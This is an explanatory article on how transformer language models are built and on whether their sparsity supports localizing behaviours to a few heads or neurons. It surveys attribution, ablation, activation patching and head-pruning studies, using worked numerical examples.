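# Sparsity in language models and the argument for localizing behaviour to a subset of parameters

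## The parts of a language model and the argument in outline

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its output depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. A model often has many billions of parameters. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer.

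Researchers noticed early that they could delete many of a trained transformer's parts, or set many of its weights to zero, and the model would still do its tasks about as well as before. This property is generally called sparsity. It raised the hope that, if most of a model hardly matters for a given behaviour, the behaviour might depend on a small part that someone could find and study. Localization is the claim that a behaviour does depend on an identified small part. The claim matters in practice because anyone who wants to correct a fault in a model would rather change a few weights than retrain all of them.

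The argument from sparsity to localization has several parts, and understanding them requires knowing what a transformer consists of.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer handles text, such as the prompt "Rome is in", as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table, the embedding, supplies a vector for each token. In OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters, that vector is a list of 9,216 numbers. It becomes the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector of the same length that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a set of attention heads adds its outputs to the stream, and then a feedforward layer adds its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any point, the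 stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and "Italy" should get the highest.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one token to another. At the position of "in", a head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query, and the vector of each token so far by a second matrix to get a key. The dot product of query and key, after scaling and a softmax, fixes how much weight each token gets, and the weights add up to one. A third matrix turns each token's vector into a value. The head takes the weighted average of the values, and a fourth matrix maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream.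 In symbols, the head's output at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, aᵢⱼ is the weight on that position, and W_V and W_O are the third and fourth matrices. The query and key matrices settle where the information comes from, and the other two settle what the head copies. In "Rome is in", a head might put most of its weight on "Rome" and carry something about the city over to the last position, where the prediction happens.

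The heads of one layer run in parallel, and each has its own output. Ordinary transformer code joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is exactly equivalent to cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products.

The feedforward layer, which many papers call an MLP or FFN, processes each token separately. A first matrix maps the token's vector to a longer list of numbers (36,864 of them in OPT-66B), a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix maps the list back down. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call each value in the long list, after the nonlinear function, a "neuron". Each neuron has one column in the first matrix, which determines which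 inputs make it large, and one row in the second, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its value. The layer's output is therefore a sum with one term per neuron. OPT's nonlinear function replaces every negative number with zero, so some of those terms can be zero on a given token. Many recent models use a gated version, in which a third matrix supplies a factor for each entry, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. The output is still a sum over neurons in this version.

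The nonlinear function is also why researchers single out neurons rather than individual numbers in the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so no individual number in the stream is special. But rotating the neurons would change the result, because the function acts on each one separately. According to Ferrando and colleagues, this makes neurons more likely than arbitrary directions to mean something on their own.

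### The prediction as a sum

Everything in the final vector got there by addition. Write e for the embedding of the last token, aᵢ for the output of each head at that position, and mₗ for the output of each feedforward layer. The logit of a candidate token w is the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector u_w, which is that token's column in the unembedding matrix. Since a dot product distributes over a sum,

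logit(w) = e·u_w + Σᵢ aᵢ·u_w + Σₗ mₗ·u_w

The score for "Italy" is thus a sum with one entry for the embedding, one for each head and one for each feedforward layer. Some of the entries are negative. Such an entry is usually called the component's direct logit attribution, where a component is a head, a feedforward layer or a neuron. For every prompt, we can calculate exactly which entries are large. If a few entries made up most of the total, we would know which components to examine first.

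The formula leaves out one operation. Just before the unembedding, a transformer divides the final vector by its overall size, which depends on all the components together. For a single prompt, this size is one number that can be computed and put back into the formula. Gao and Gao (2026) did this in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* for recent open models of three to four billion parameters. Their prompts listed a dozen sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label for its class, such as "foo" or "bar", and ended with a new sentence for the model to label. They tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The components' contributions added up to the model's own margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B (a difference of 0.05 nats changes the ratio of two probabilities by about 5 percent). In Qwen3-4B the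 margin averaged 0.68 nats, of which heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 and heads in the nine layers before those 0.14, while the late feedforward layers reduced it by 0.11.

Gao and Gao call the sum an accounting identity and do not count it as evidence for their theory of how the model does the task. They are right, because the identity would also hold in a model with random weights.

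The entries are also an imperfect guide to what happens when somebody removes a component. Picture a toy transformer with two heads, one after the other, in which each head does nothing but multiply the vector x by a matrix, W¹ for the earlier head and W² for the later one. With U for the unembedding, the logits multiply out to

xU + xW¹U + xW²U + xW¹W²U

The last term is what the later head computes from the earlier head's output. Direct attribution credits it to the later head, which wrote it into the stream, but deleting the earlier head removes it too. Gao and Gao found an example in Qwen3-4B. When they flipped the classes in the prompt so that the other label became correct, the heads that pick out the matching labels directly accounted for about a quarter of the change in the margin. But on a related set of prompts, copying the outputs of just twenty of those heads from a flipped prompt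 into the original reproduced sixty percent of the change, because later components passed on what those heads supplied.

The terms separate less cleanly in a real model than in the toy. The feedforward layers and rescaling steps are nonlinear, so changing one component alters what all the later ones add, and no simple formula predicts how. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises this objection and adds that the last state of any neural network can be written as a sum over layers, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the others. That is true, but such a sum attributes the whole state to the last layer, whereas a transformer's sum spreads it over hundreds or thousands of components. The objection does hold against the stronger claim that the additive design alone guarantees that components have separable effects.

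Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split the sum into entries for single neurons and single channels of attention heads in eighteen models, and found that most of it cancels. The entries that pushed against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net total. Whether a prediction rests on few entries or many therefore depends on how they are counted. Oskin counted between three thousand and two hundred thousand by absolute size, but only dozens when measuring against the net total.

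### Where the parameters sit

A feedforward layer is much larger than an attention head. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) give the dimensions of OPT-66B in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*. The model has 64 layers with 72 heads each, or 4,608 heads in total. Each head has four blocks of 9,216 by 128, or about 4.7 million parameters. Each feedforward layer has two matrices of 9,216 by 36,864, or about 679 million parameters.

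| Part of OPT-66B | How many | Parameters in each | Parameters in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 4,608 | 4.7 million | 21.7 billion |
| Feedforward layer | 64 | 679 million | 43.4 billion |
| Neuron (within the feedforward layers) | 2.4 million | 18,432 | the same 43.4 billion |

(The 43.4 billion is Bansal and colleagues' figure; multiplying out the dimensions gives slightly more, just under 43.5 billion.)

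About two thirds of the model's parameters are in its feedforward layers. The attention heads hold at most a third, though the model would be useless without them because no information could pass between tokens. Much of the work on localization has been about heads, so its findings concern only that smaller share of the weights in a model like this one. Elhage and colleagues left feedforward layers out of the small models they studied, and said they had had much less success in understanding those layers.

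Heads are also appealing partly because a model has only a few thousand of them, few enough that one can hope to survey them all. Even that can take too much computation. Bansal and colleagues removed each of the 64 feedforward layers in turn and measured the damage, but they judged this infeasible for 4,608 heads and estimated the damage from gradients instead. Heads in newer models are not always self-contained. Qwen3-4B has 32 heads in each layer but only eight sets of key and value matrices, so every four heads share one set.

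### From removable parts to localized behaviour

Ferrando and colleagues write that early studies found "a high degree of sparsity in model capabilities". For example, one could remove a significant fraction of the heads without necessarily hurting performance. They cite two studies from 2019, one by Michel and colleagues and one by Voita and colleagues, and say that these results "motivated a new line of research" on how a model's components contribute to its abilities.

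That is a modest historical claim, and others have drawn stronger conclusions from the same findings. In a master's thesis, *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, Sakarvadia (2024) takes the research to show that neural networks are very sparse, meaning that a small subset of weights is often responsible for much of what a model does. The main evidence cited is the "lottery ticket" work, which found small subnetworks that perform nearly as well as the full network. But a subnetwork that performs well by itself may not be what produces the behaviour in the full network. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, also start from the early head-removal studies. Their method for finding the important heads rests on two stated assumptions: that only a few heads contribute significantly to any given task, and that the effects of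 removing several heads roughly add up. They conclude from their experiments that the localization of capabilities is a general organizing principle of transformers.

To get from removable parts to a conclusion of that kind, the argument needs four premises.

1. One can remove large parts of a trained model with little loss.
2. The removable parts contribute little in the intact model.
3. The parts that matter for one behaviour differ from those that matter for others.
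4. Those parts coincide with units we can name, such as heads and neurons.

By deleting parts of a model, an experimenter can directly observe only the effect of removing them. Concluding that those parts contributed little is an interpretation, and it can be wrong even when the removal did no harm. If two attention heads do the same job, either one can be removed without harm, even though both may have been contributing before the removal.

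Removal alone also does not show that different behaviours depend on different parts. Suppose a model can still translate, answer questions and do arithmetic after half its attention heads are removed. The remaining heads might include a separate group for each ability, but every ability might just as well need all of them. In that case, the model needs fewer heads than it has, but its abilities are no more localized.

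The premise about nameable units is doubtful for a different reason. Engineers built the model from heads and neurons, but training need not divide functions along the same boundaries. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), neurons, parameters and heads often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats finding a better way of "carving neural networks at their joints" as an unsolved problem. One reason for the doubt is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. If the hypothesis is right, a behaviour could depend on a very small part of the model and still seem to be spread throughout it when examined neuron by neuron.

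### A research strategy and a claim about the model

People draw two conclusions from these premises, and the two are easy to confuse. The more modest one is that examining single components is a research strategy worth trying. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), which draws on work by the philosophers of science Bechtel and Richardson, treats decomposition (breaking a system into parts and operations) and localization (matching the operations to the parts) as heuristics of discovery. A heuristic can be useful even when the assumption behind it is wrong, because the way it fails is informative. But the same paper holds that anyone who localizes a function is committed to showing, by suitable methods, that something in the system performs it.

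Studying OPT-66B's 4,608 heads one by one would be a poor use of time if each did a little of everything. The removal studies gave some reason to expect that the work is divided less evenly, which was enough to justify studying individual heads as a research strategy.

The strong conclusion is that each behaviour resides in a small part of the model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) calls this the circuit hypothesis, where a circuit is a subnetwork that carries out one behaviour. Under the paper's criteria, an ideal circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model does, the model should be unable to perform the task without it, and it should contain no unnecessary connections. By these criteria, removing many heads with little loss of performance is weak evidence for the hypothesis. It shows that some smaller network preserves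 performance, but not whether the model would lose the ability if one removed that network and kept the rest.

The strong conclusion must also specify how small the part is and how much behaviour it accounts for. Oskin argues that a handful to a few dozen components, counted as single neurons and attention channels, are responsible for any one prediction. Gao and Gao try to explain an ability rather than a single prediction, and they identify a set of 189 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-4B. Both call what they found a circuit. The two counts are compatible, since each prediction could use a different small set while the ability as a whole draws on many, but they have quite different implications for what it would take to edit or remove a behaviour.

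The strong conclusion requires all four premises to be true, but the modest one could hold even if one or more are false. The later sections test each premise in turn.

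## What sparsity means and how a part's contribution is measured

The first premise is about what one can delete from a model, and the second is about how much each part contributes while the model runs. People use "sparse" for both, and also for cases where many neurons are zero on a given token. A model can have any of these properties without the others, so evidence for one is not by itself evidence for another.

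### Weights, activations and contributions

Weight sparsity is the share of a model's parameters that are zero. The L0 norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖₀, is the number of its nonzero entries, so a matrix with N entries has weight sparsity 1 − ‖W‖₀/N. The L0 norm isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every weight leaves it unchanged. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons whose activations are zero, or close to zero, on a given input.

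A tiny feedforward layer might have three inputs, three neurons and a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The table gives two possible versions of this layer's first matrix, with one neuron's weights on each line, and each neuron's value when the input is (1, 1, 2).

| Neuron | Weights | Weighted sum | Neuron's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix A, neuron 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
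| Matrix A, neuron 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matrix A, neuron 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Matrix B, neuron 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Matrix B, neuron 2 | 1, −2, −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Matrix B, neuron 3 | −1, 2, −1 | −1 | 0 |

Matrix A has an L0 norm of 3, meaning that six of its nine weights are zero, yet every neuron is active. In matrix B, two of the three neurons are inactive even though none of the weights are zero.

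Sparse contribution means that a few components account for most of the effect on a behaviour. This depends on how the later matrices use the neurons' values. With matrix A, the three neurons' values are 2, 1 and 6. Suppose that each unit of these values adds 3, 6 and 1, respectively, to the logit of the predicted token. Each neuron then contributes 6. If each unit instead adds 0.1, 0.1 and 2, with matrix A and the neurons' values unchanged, the contributions are 0.2, 0.1 and 12, and the third neuron accounts for nearly all of the effect.

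Weight sparsity and activation sparsity can still occur together in trained models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They imposed activation sparsity separately, by keeping only the largest quarter of the values at various points in each layer, but they also found that sparser weights alone made the residual stream more concentrated in a few large entries.

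An ordinary model has almost no weights that are exactly zero. Calling such a model "50 percent sparse" means that someone set half of its weights to zero and its performance stayed acceptable. Whether it did depends on the test and the standard chosen. Measuring activation sparsity often requires a threshold too, because nonlinear functions such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses, turn most negative numbers into small negative numbers rather than zeros.

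When sparsity refers to contribution, the number of parts counted depends on the total their contributions are measured against. For the same predictions, Oskin counted dozens of parts using one total and thousands using another.

### Zeros that stay and zeros that move

The zeros in matrix A are there for every input, whereas which neurons are silent in matrix B depends on the input. On (4, 1, 1) the second neuron is active and the third is silent, while on (1, 3, 1) the third is active and the second is silent. Deleting both neurons because they were silent on (1, 1, 2) would therefore damage the layer.

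Pruning creates fixed sparsity. Unstructured pruning sets the individual weights that seem least important to zero and keeps the matrix's shape. Structured pruning deletes whole units, such as a neuron with its column in the first matrix and its row in the second, or a head with all four of its blocks. This leaves smaller matrices, which any computer can multiply faster. Scattered zeros bring much less benefit, because graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues put the matrix units of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations per second and the rest of the chip at about 60 trillion. Recent chips support a compromise in which at least two weights in every group of four are zero, which can at most double the speed.

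The distinction also matters for the localization argument, because a model that still works after losing half its weights might need every one of its heads and neurons, much as matrix A uses all three neurons with only three weights. Results from unstructured pruning therefore give little support to the premise that the important parts match units we can name.

Mixture-of-experts models replace a feedforward layer with several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If the router picks two of eight experts, three quarters of the layer's expert weights are idle on any one token. Gao and colleagues still classify these models as weight-dense, because nearly all the expert weights are nonzero and the next token may need a different pair of experts. The layer in this example has about four times as many nonzero weights as an ordinary layer that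 does the same amount of computation per token. It is sparse in the sense that each token uses only a fraction of its weights, but that doesn't show how many of them could be deleted.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has only three attention heads and one feedforward layer, and has to complete "Rome is in" with either "Italy" or "France". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the embedding contributes nothing, there is no rescaling before the unembedding, and no part's output depends on any other's. With two candidates, the softmax depends only on d, the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "France", and the probability of "Italy" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

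| Part | Added to "Italy" | Added to "France" | Difference | Probability of "Italy" without this part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | −1.0 | +3.0 | 27% |
| Head B | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 88% |
| Head C | −0.5 | +1.5 | −2.0 | 98% |
| Feedforward layer | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | 73% |
| All four together | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | (88% with every part present) |

Removing head A lowers the probability of "Italy" by 61 percentage points, removing the feedforward layer lowers it by 15, and removing head C raises it by 10.

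The first two columns of numbers are the parts' direct logit attributions, the dot products a·u_w introduced earlier. The third column is a·(u_Italy − u_France). Head B shows why the difference is usually the better measure. It adds 1.5 to "Italy", which looks substantial, but it adds just as much to "France", so removing it doesn't change the difference between the two logits.

Changes in probability are harder to compare. Removing the feedforward layer here lowers the probability by 15 points, but if someone had already removed head C, removing the layer would lower the logit difference from 4 to 3 and the probability by only 3 points. The layer's contribution to the logits is the same in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference for this reason. They note that a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the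 probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Direct attribution misses effects that pass through other components. In the earlier toy model with two heads, if the feedforward layer adds its point to "Italy" only when head A has carried over the information about "Rome", removing head A lowers the logit difference by 4 points, and the probability falls to 12%. Head A's direct attribution is still only 3 points, because it leaves out the point added by the feedforward layer.

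Direct logit attribution can also credit a component with an effect that later components cancel. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which six of the eight heads in the third layer together removed about 90 percent of what one first-layer head had written into the residual stream. They then wrote prompts on which that early head had a large attribution, such as one about a cupboard that ends in "either on the top or on the", where the model predicts "bottom". When they gave the head unrelated text as its input, its attribution to "bottom" over "top" hardly changed, so it can't have been responding to the cupboard. Other heads with high attributions on the same prompts did react strongly to the swap. This is one head in one small model, but it shows that a large attribution alone doesn't establish a role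 in the prediction.

### Removing a part and choosing what to put in its place

Ablation measures the effect of a part by disabling it and running the model again:

Δ(c) = loss with component c disabled − loss of the intact model

Because all the later layers recompute after a part is removed, Δ includes indirect effects that direct attribution misses, as well as the later layers' response to the removal. When Oskin removed the top-contributing components from a model of GPT-2's smallest size, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their direct contributions, because the remaining components computed something different. So a small Δ may mean that the part does little, or that other parts can do the same job, which a later section discusses.

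"Disabling" a component means replacing its output with some other value, because the later layers always need a number to work with. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zero.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input, usually drawn at random.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into a constant and a deviation, a(x) = μ + δ(x), and the same split works for any component. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose one entry of a head's output averages 10 and always stays between 9.8 and 10.2. All the later layers have been trained with that 10 present in the residual stream, so it acts much like a fixed setting of the model. Zeroing the head moves the entry fifty times further from its average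 than any real input does. Later neurons that are normally active may turn off, others may turn on, and the rescaling steps will divide by a different number. This puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and its performance may collapse even though the head carried almost no information about the input.

Mean ablation and resampling also have problems. If a head writes +5 on half of all inputs and −5 on the other half, mean ablation replaces its output with 0, a value the head never writes. Resampling uses a value the head does write, but that value may contradict the rest of the computation, for instance by inserting information about Paris into a sentence about Rome.

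Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of real information "deletion" and the insertion of false information "spoofing". To minimize spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tried this on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median head or feedforward layer, the damage from the best constant was 11 percent of the damage from zeroing, 18 percent of that from resampling and 33 percent of that from using the mean. So for a typical part, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing came from the inserted value rather than from the lost information.

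The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter much. When Bair and colleagues disabled the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for grade-school maths problems, the score dropped by 41 percent with zeros and 36 percent with means. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from setting selected units to zero with the damage from setting them to their mean, and found correlations above 0.98 in most of its models but only 0.54 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the mean activations were almost exactly zero, so both methods set the units to nearly the same value. The agreement was therefore almost guaranteed and shows little about which method is better.

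The bias of zero ablation matters less for the sparsity argument than it might seem. Pruning a head has the same effect as setting its output to zero, so zero ablation directly tests whether the head can be deleted. Li and Janson also prove that their best constant never does more damage than zeroing. So if zeroing a part is harmless, losing the information it carried must be nearly harmless too, at least on the inputs in the test. Large drops in performance are ambiguous, since zeroing a head may cause one merely because the head supplies a constant.

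### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second prompt that the experimenter has chosen to differ in one respect. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with "Rome is in" and "Paris is in". One runs the model on the Paris prompt and saves the output of some component. Then one runs the model on the Rome prompt, overwrites the same component's output with the saved value, and lets the later layers continue. If the answer changes from "Italy" to "France", the component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. With x for the original prompt, x′ for the other one and L for the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, the effect is

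I(c) = L(x, with c set to its value on x′) − L(x)

The result of patching depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" picks out components that handle the landmark, whereas patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out those that register the language. Patching a component that does the same thing on both prompts has no effect, however important the component is. Gao and colleagues had this problem with a task in which a model had to recall whether a Python variable was a set or a string. The variable's name was the same within each pair of prompts, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name, and they used mean ablation instead.

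Patching and ablation can also contradict each other. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves for a simplified additive model that patching measures the difference between a component's contributions on the two prompts, while ablation measures the size of its contribution on one of them, and that neither quantity limits the other. For example, suppose two heads each add +2 to the score for "Italy" relative to "France" on the Rome prompt and −1 on the Paris prompt. The totals are +4 and −2, so the model answers both prompts correctly. Copying either head from the Rome run into the Paris run changes the total to 2 − 1 = +1, which flips the answer to "Italy". Zeroing either head in the Paris run leaves −1, so the answer is still "France". Both measurements are correct, even though each head looks decisive under patching and dispensable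 under ablation.

### Estimating importance from gradients

Both methods need a separate run of the model for every part. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neuron values to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which can be computed for all parts at once.

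The score that many head-pruning studies use comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, one of the two early head-removal studies that prompted this line of research. They multiply the output of each head h by a mask variable ξ_h, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone, and ask how steeply the loss L changes with ξ_h. By the chain rule, that slope is the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The importance score is its average absolute value over the data:

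I_h = average over inputs x of | Att_h(x) · ∂L(x)/∂Att_h(x) |

Taking absolute values before averaging keeps inputs where a head helps from cancelling inputs where it hurts. One forward and one backward pass per input are enough to score every head.

The score assumes that the slope at ξ_h = 1 stays the same all the way to 0. This assumption fails in the Rome example when the loss is −log of the probability of "Italy". At a probability of 88%, the loss falls at a rate of 0.119 per point of logit difference, so a part's score is 0.119 times the size of its contribution.

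| Part | Gradient score | Estimate with the second-order term | Actual change in loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.36 | +0.83 | +1.19 |
| Head B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head C | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Feedforward layer | 0.12 | +0.17 | +0.19 |

The score for head A is less than a third of the true effect. The model is already fairly confident, so the loss is almost flat where the gradient is taken and gets steep only after head A is removed. Taking the absolute value also hides that head C is harmful. Someone who pruned the lowest scores first would remove head B and then the feedforward layer, even though removing head C would improve the prediction.

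Attribution patching applies the same shortcut to activation patching. It multiplies the gradient by the change in the component's output between the two prompts, a(x′) − a(x). Replacing a(x′) with zero and averaging the absolute values gives Michel and colleagues' score. Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which the method misses important components. In the first, an attention weight is already close to 0 or 1, so the softmax is locally flat and the gradient is tiny, even though the patch would change the weight a lot. In the second, a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, so a small error in either can make the estimate far too small. They developed corrections for both, and recommend using the estimates to choose candidates and then running activation patching on the top ones.

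Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the component's output and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the measured behaviour. The third column of the table adds this term to the Rome example (with the sign of the effect restored), which moves the feedforward layer back above head C. Calculating the term requires differentiating through the whole network. The resulting curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own nonlinear function and almost uncorrelated with it, and a correction based only on the component's own curvature was worse than no correction. The full correction, applied in five small steps, reduced the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

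### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the model fails without it. A set of parts is sufficient if the model succeeds with everything else disabled. In the Rome example, head A is necessary because "France" scores higher than "Italy" when head A is disabled. The feedforward layer is unnecessary, but it is sufficient by itself because "Italy" still leads by one point with everything else disabled.

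Head A is also sufficient, as any necessary part would be in a purely additive model like this one. Removing a part can reverse the answer only if that part contributes more than the whole net difference, and such a part would give the right answer alone. This stops being true when parts depend on each other. Heimersheim and Nanda consider two components that feed into a third, and patch them one at a time in both directions. "Noising" puts a value from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, to test whether a component is necessary. "Denoising" puts a value from the original prompt into a run on the altered one, to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

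| How the third component works | Noising one of the two inputs | Denoising one of the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both inputs | Behaviour breaks | No effect |
| Either input is enough | No effect | Behaviour returns |

An experimenter who patches in only one direction therefore misses one of these arrangements completely. How much this matters depends on the prompts. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked all the heads of several models by noising and again by denoising. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) on a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15 on the Mary and John task when the altered prompt used entirely different names.

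Denoising is also a weaker test of sufficiency than it sounds, because the intact model computed the copied-in value using every earlier component. Restoring a single late neuron can bring back the right answer even when several earlier heads did most of the computation.

A stricter test keeps a set of components, zeroes everything else and has the kept components compute their outputs from what is left. Oskin did this only at the position of the predicted token and let the model process the rest of the text normally. The GPT-2-sized model has 46,080 neurons and attention channels, and 53 of them carried 90% of the net contribution to a typical prediction. Removing the top 13 changed the prediction, and a search found sets of 8 that could produce it alone. Across 115 predictions, 8 randomly chosen components never produced the right one. In a separate search, replacing the zeros with an estimate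 of the missing components' normal outputs made little difference to the size of the sets, 18 components against 16.

The sets were not unique, however. Searches from two different starting points usually both succeeded, but in about a fifth of the resulting pairs, the two sets shared no components. Finding a small set that is sufficient for a prediction therefore doesn't establish that the intact model depends on that set.

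## Removing attention heads and feedforward layers

The first premise is that one can remove large parts of a trained model with little loss. Researchers have been pruning neural networks since about 1990, but the early evidence on attention heads comes from machine translation. In 2019, two groups independently removed attention heads from translation models and found that many of the heads made no visible difference. One group left the remaining weights unchanged and the other kept training them, and their estimates of how many heads a model can do without differed widely.

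### Taking heads out of a finished model

Translation models of that period had an encoder, a stack of layers that processes the source sentence, and a decoder, a second stack that produces the translation one token at a time. They had three kinds of attention. In the encoder, source tokens attend to each other. In the decoder, translated tokens attend to earlier translated tokens and, separately, to the source. The English-to-French model that Michel and colleagues studied has six layers in each stack and sixteen heads for each kind of attention in a layer, for a total of 288. It scored 36.05 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

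"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" set the output of each of the encoder's 96 heads to zero, one head at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount, and half of those raised it. The most harmful removal lowered it by about half a point. The paper then kept only the best head in a layer and deleted the other fifteen. In most layers the score hardly changed, but in the last layer of decoder-to-encoder attention it fell by 13.5 points, more than a third of its value.

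The results of the one-head experiment are somewhat too favourable, because Michel and colleagues chose the best head on the same test set that they used to measure the result. When they chose it on separate data, only half of the translation model's layers could run on one head without a significant loss, and the damage in that last layer grew to almost 19 points. The other model in the study was BERT, an encoder-only model from Google, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All twelve of its layers could run on one head without a significant loss, even when the head was chosen on separate data.

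These experiments don't show how many heads can be removed at once, because an effect too small to detect may still not be zero. If 88 heads each contributed an unnoticeable 0.05 BLEU, removing them all would lower the score by 4.4 points even if the effects merely added up. Michel and colleagues therefore ranked all the heads by the gradient score described earlier and removed them from the bottom, ten percent at a time, without retraining. The translation model could lose about 20 percent of its heads, and BERT about 40 percent, before performance fell sharply. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave worse results, so that effect is a poor guide to what happens when many heads are removed together.

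The share of heads that could be removed also varied with the task and the kind of attention. BERT could lose up to 60 percent of its heads when classifying sentences as positive or negative. The translation model still scored around 30 with only a fifth of the heads in either encoder or decoder self-attention. Removing more than 60 percent of the decoder-to-encoder heads was catastrophic, unsurprisingly, since the source sentence reaches the translation only through those heads.

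### Pruning while the model keeps training

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) first looked for heads with a recognizable function. Their main model translates from English to Russian and has 48 encoder heads. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight went to the same relative position, either the previous token or the next one, at least 90 percent of the time. They called it syntactic if it identified a grammatical relation, such as the subject of a verb, clearly more accurately than a guess based on the usual distance between the two words. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. To test whether the heads without an obvious function also mattered, they trained the model to select heads for removal.

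They multiplied the output of each head i by a gate gᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every input. Closing the gate (gᵢ = 0) removes the head. A penalty on the number of nonzero gates, which is the L0 norm applied to heads rather than weights, would favour closed gates, but training works by following slopes and this count has no useful slope. Lowering a gate from 0.8 to 0.1 doesn't change the count, which drops only when the gate reaches exactly zero.

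Voita and colleagues got around this by making each gate random during training. The procedure for drawing a gate has three steps:

1. Draw a number between 0 and 1 from a smooth distribution whose shape depends on a trainable parameter φᵢ.
2. Stretch the range slightly at both ends, for instance to run from −0.1 to 1.1.
3. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

With that stretch, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, a draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and a draw of 0.97 becomes 1.064 and then 1. The gate is therefore exactly zero with some positive probability, and this probability changes smoothly as φᵢ changes. The new penalty is the expected number of open gates:

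L_C = Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0))

For three heads whose gates are closed with probability 0.01, 0.4 and 0.95, the penalty is 0.99 + 0.6 + 0.05 = 1.64. Training minimizes the ordinary translation loss plus λ·L_C, so closing a head lowers the total if it raises the translation loss by less than λ. A larger λ leaves fewer heads open. Voita and colleagues found that almost every gate ended up nearly always open or nearly always closed, so one can remove the randomness and treat the model as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

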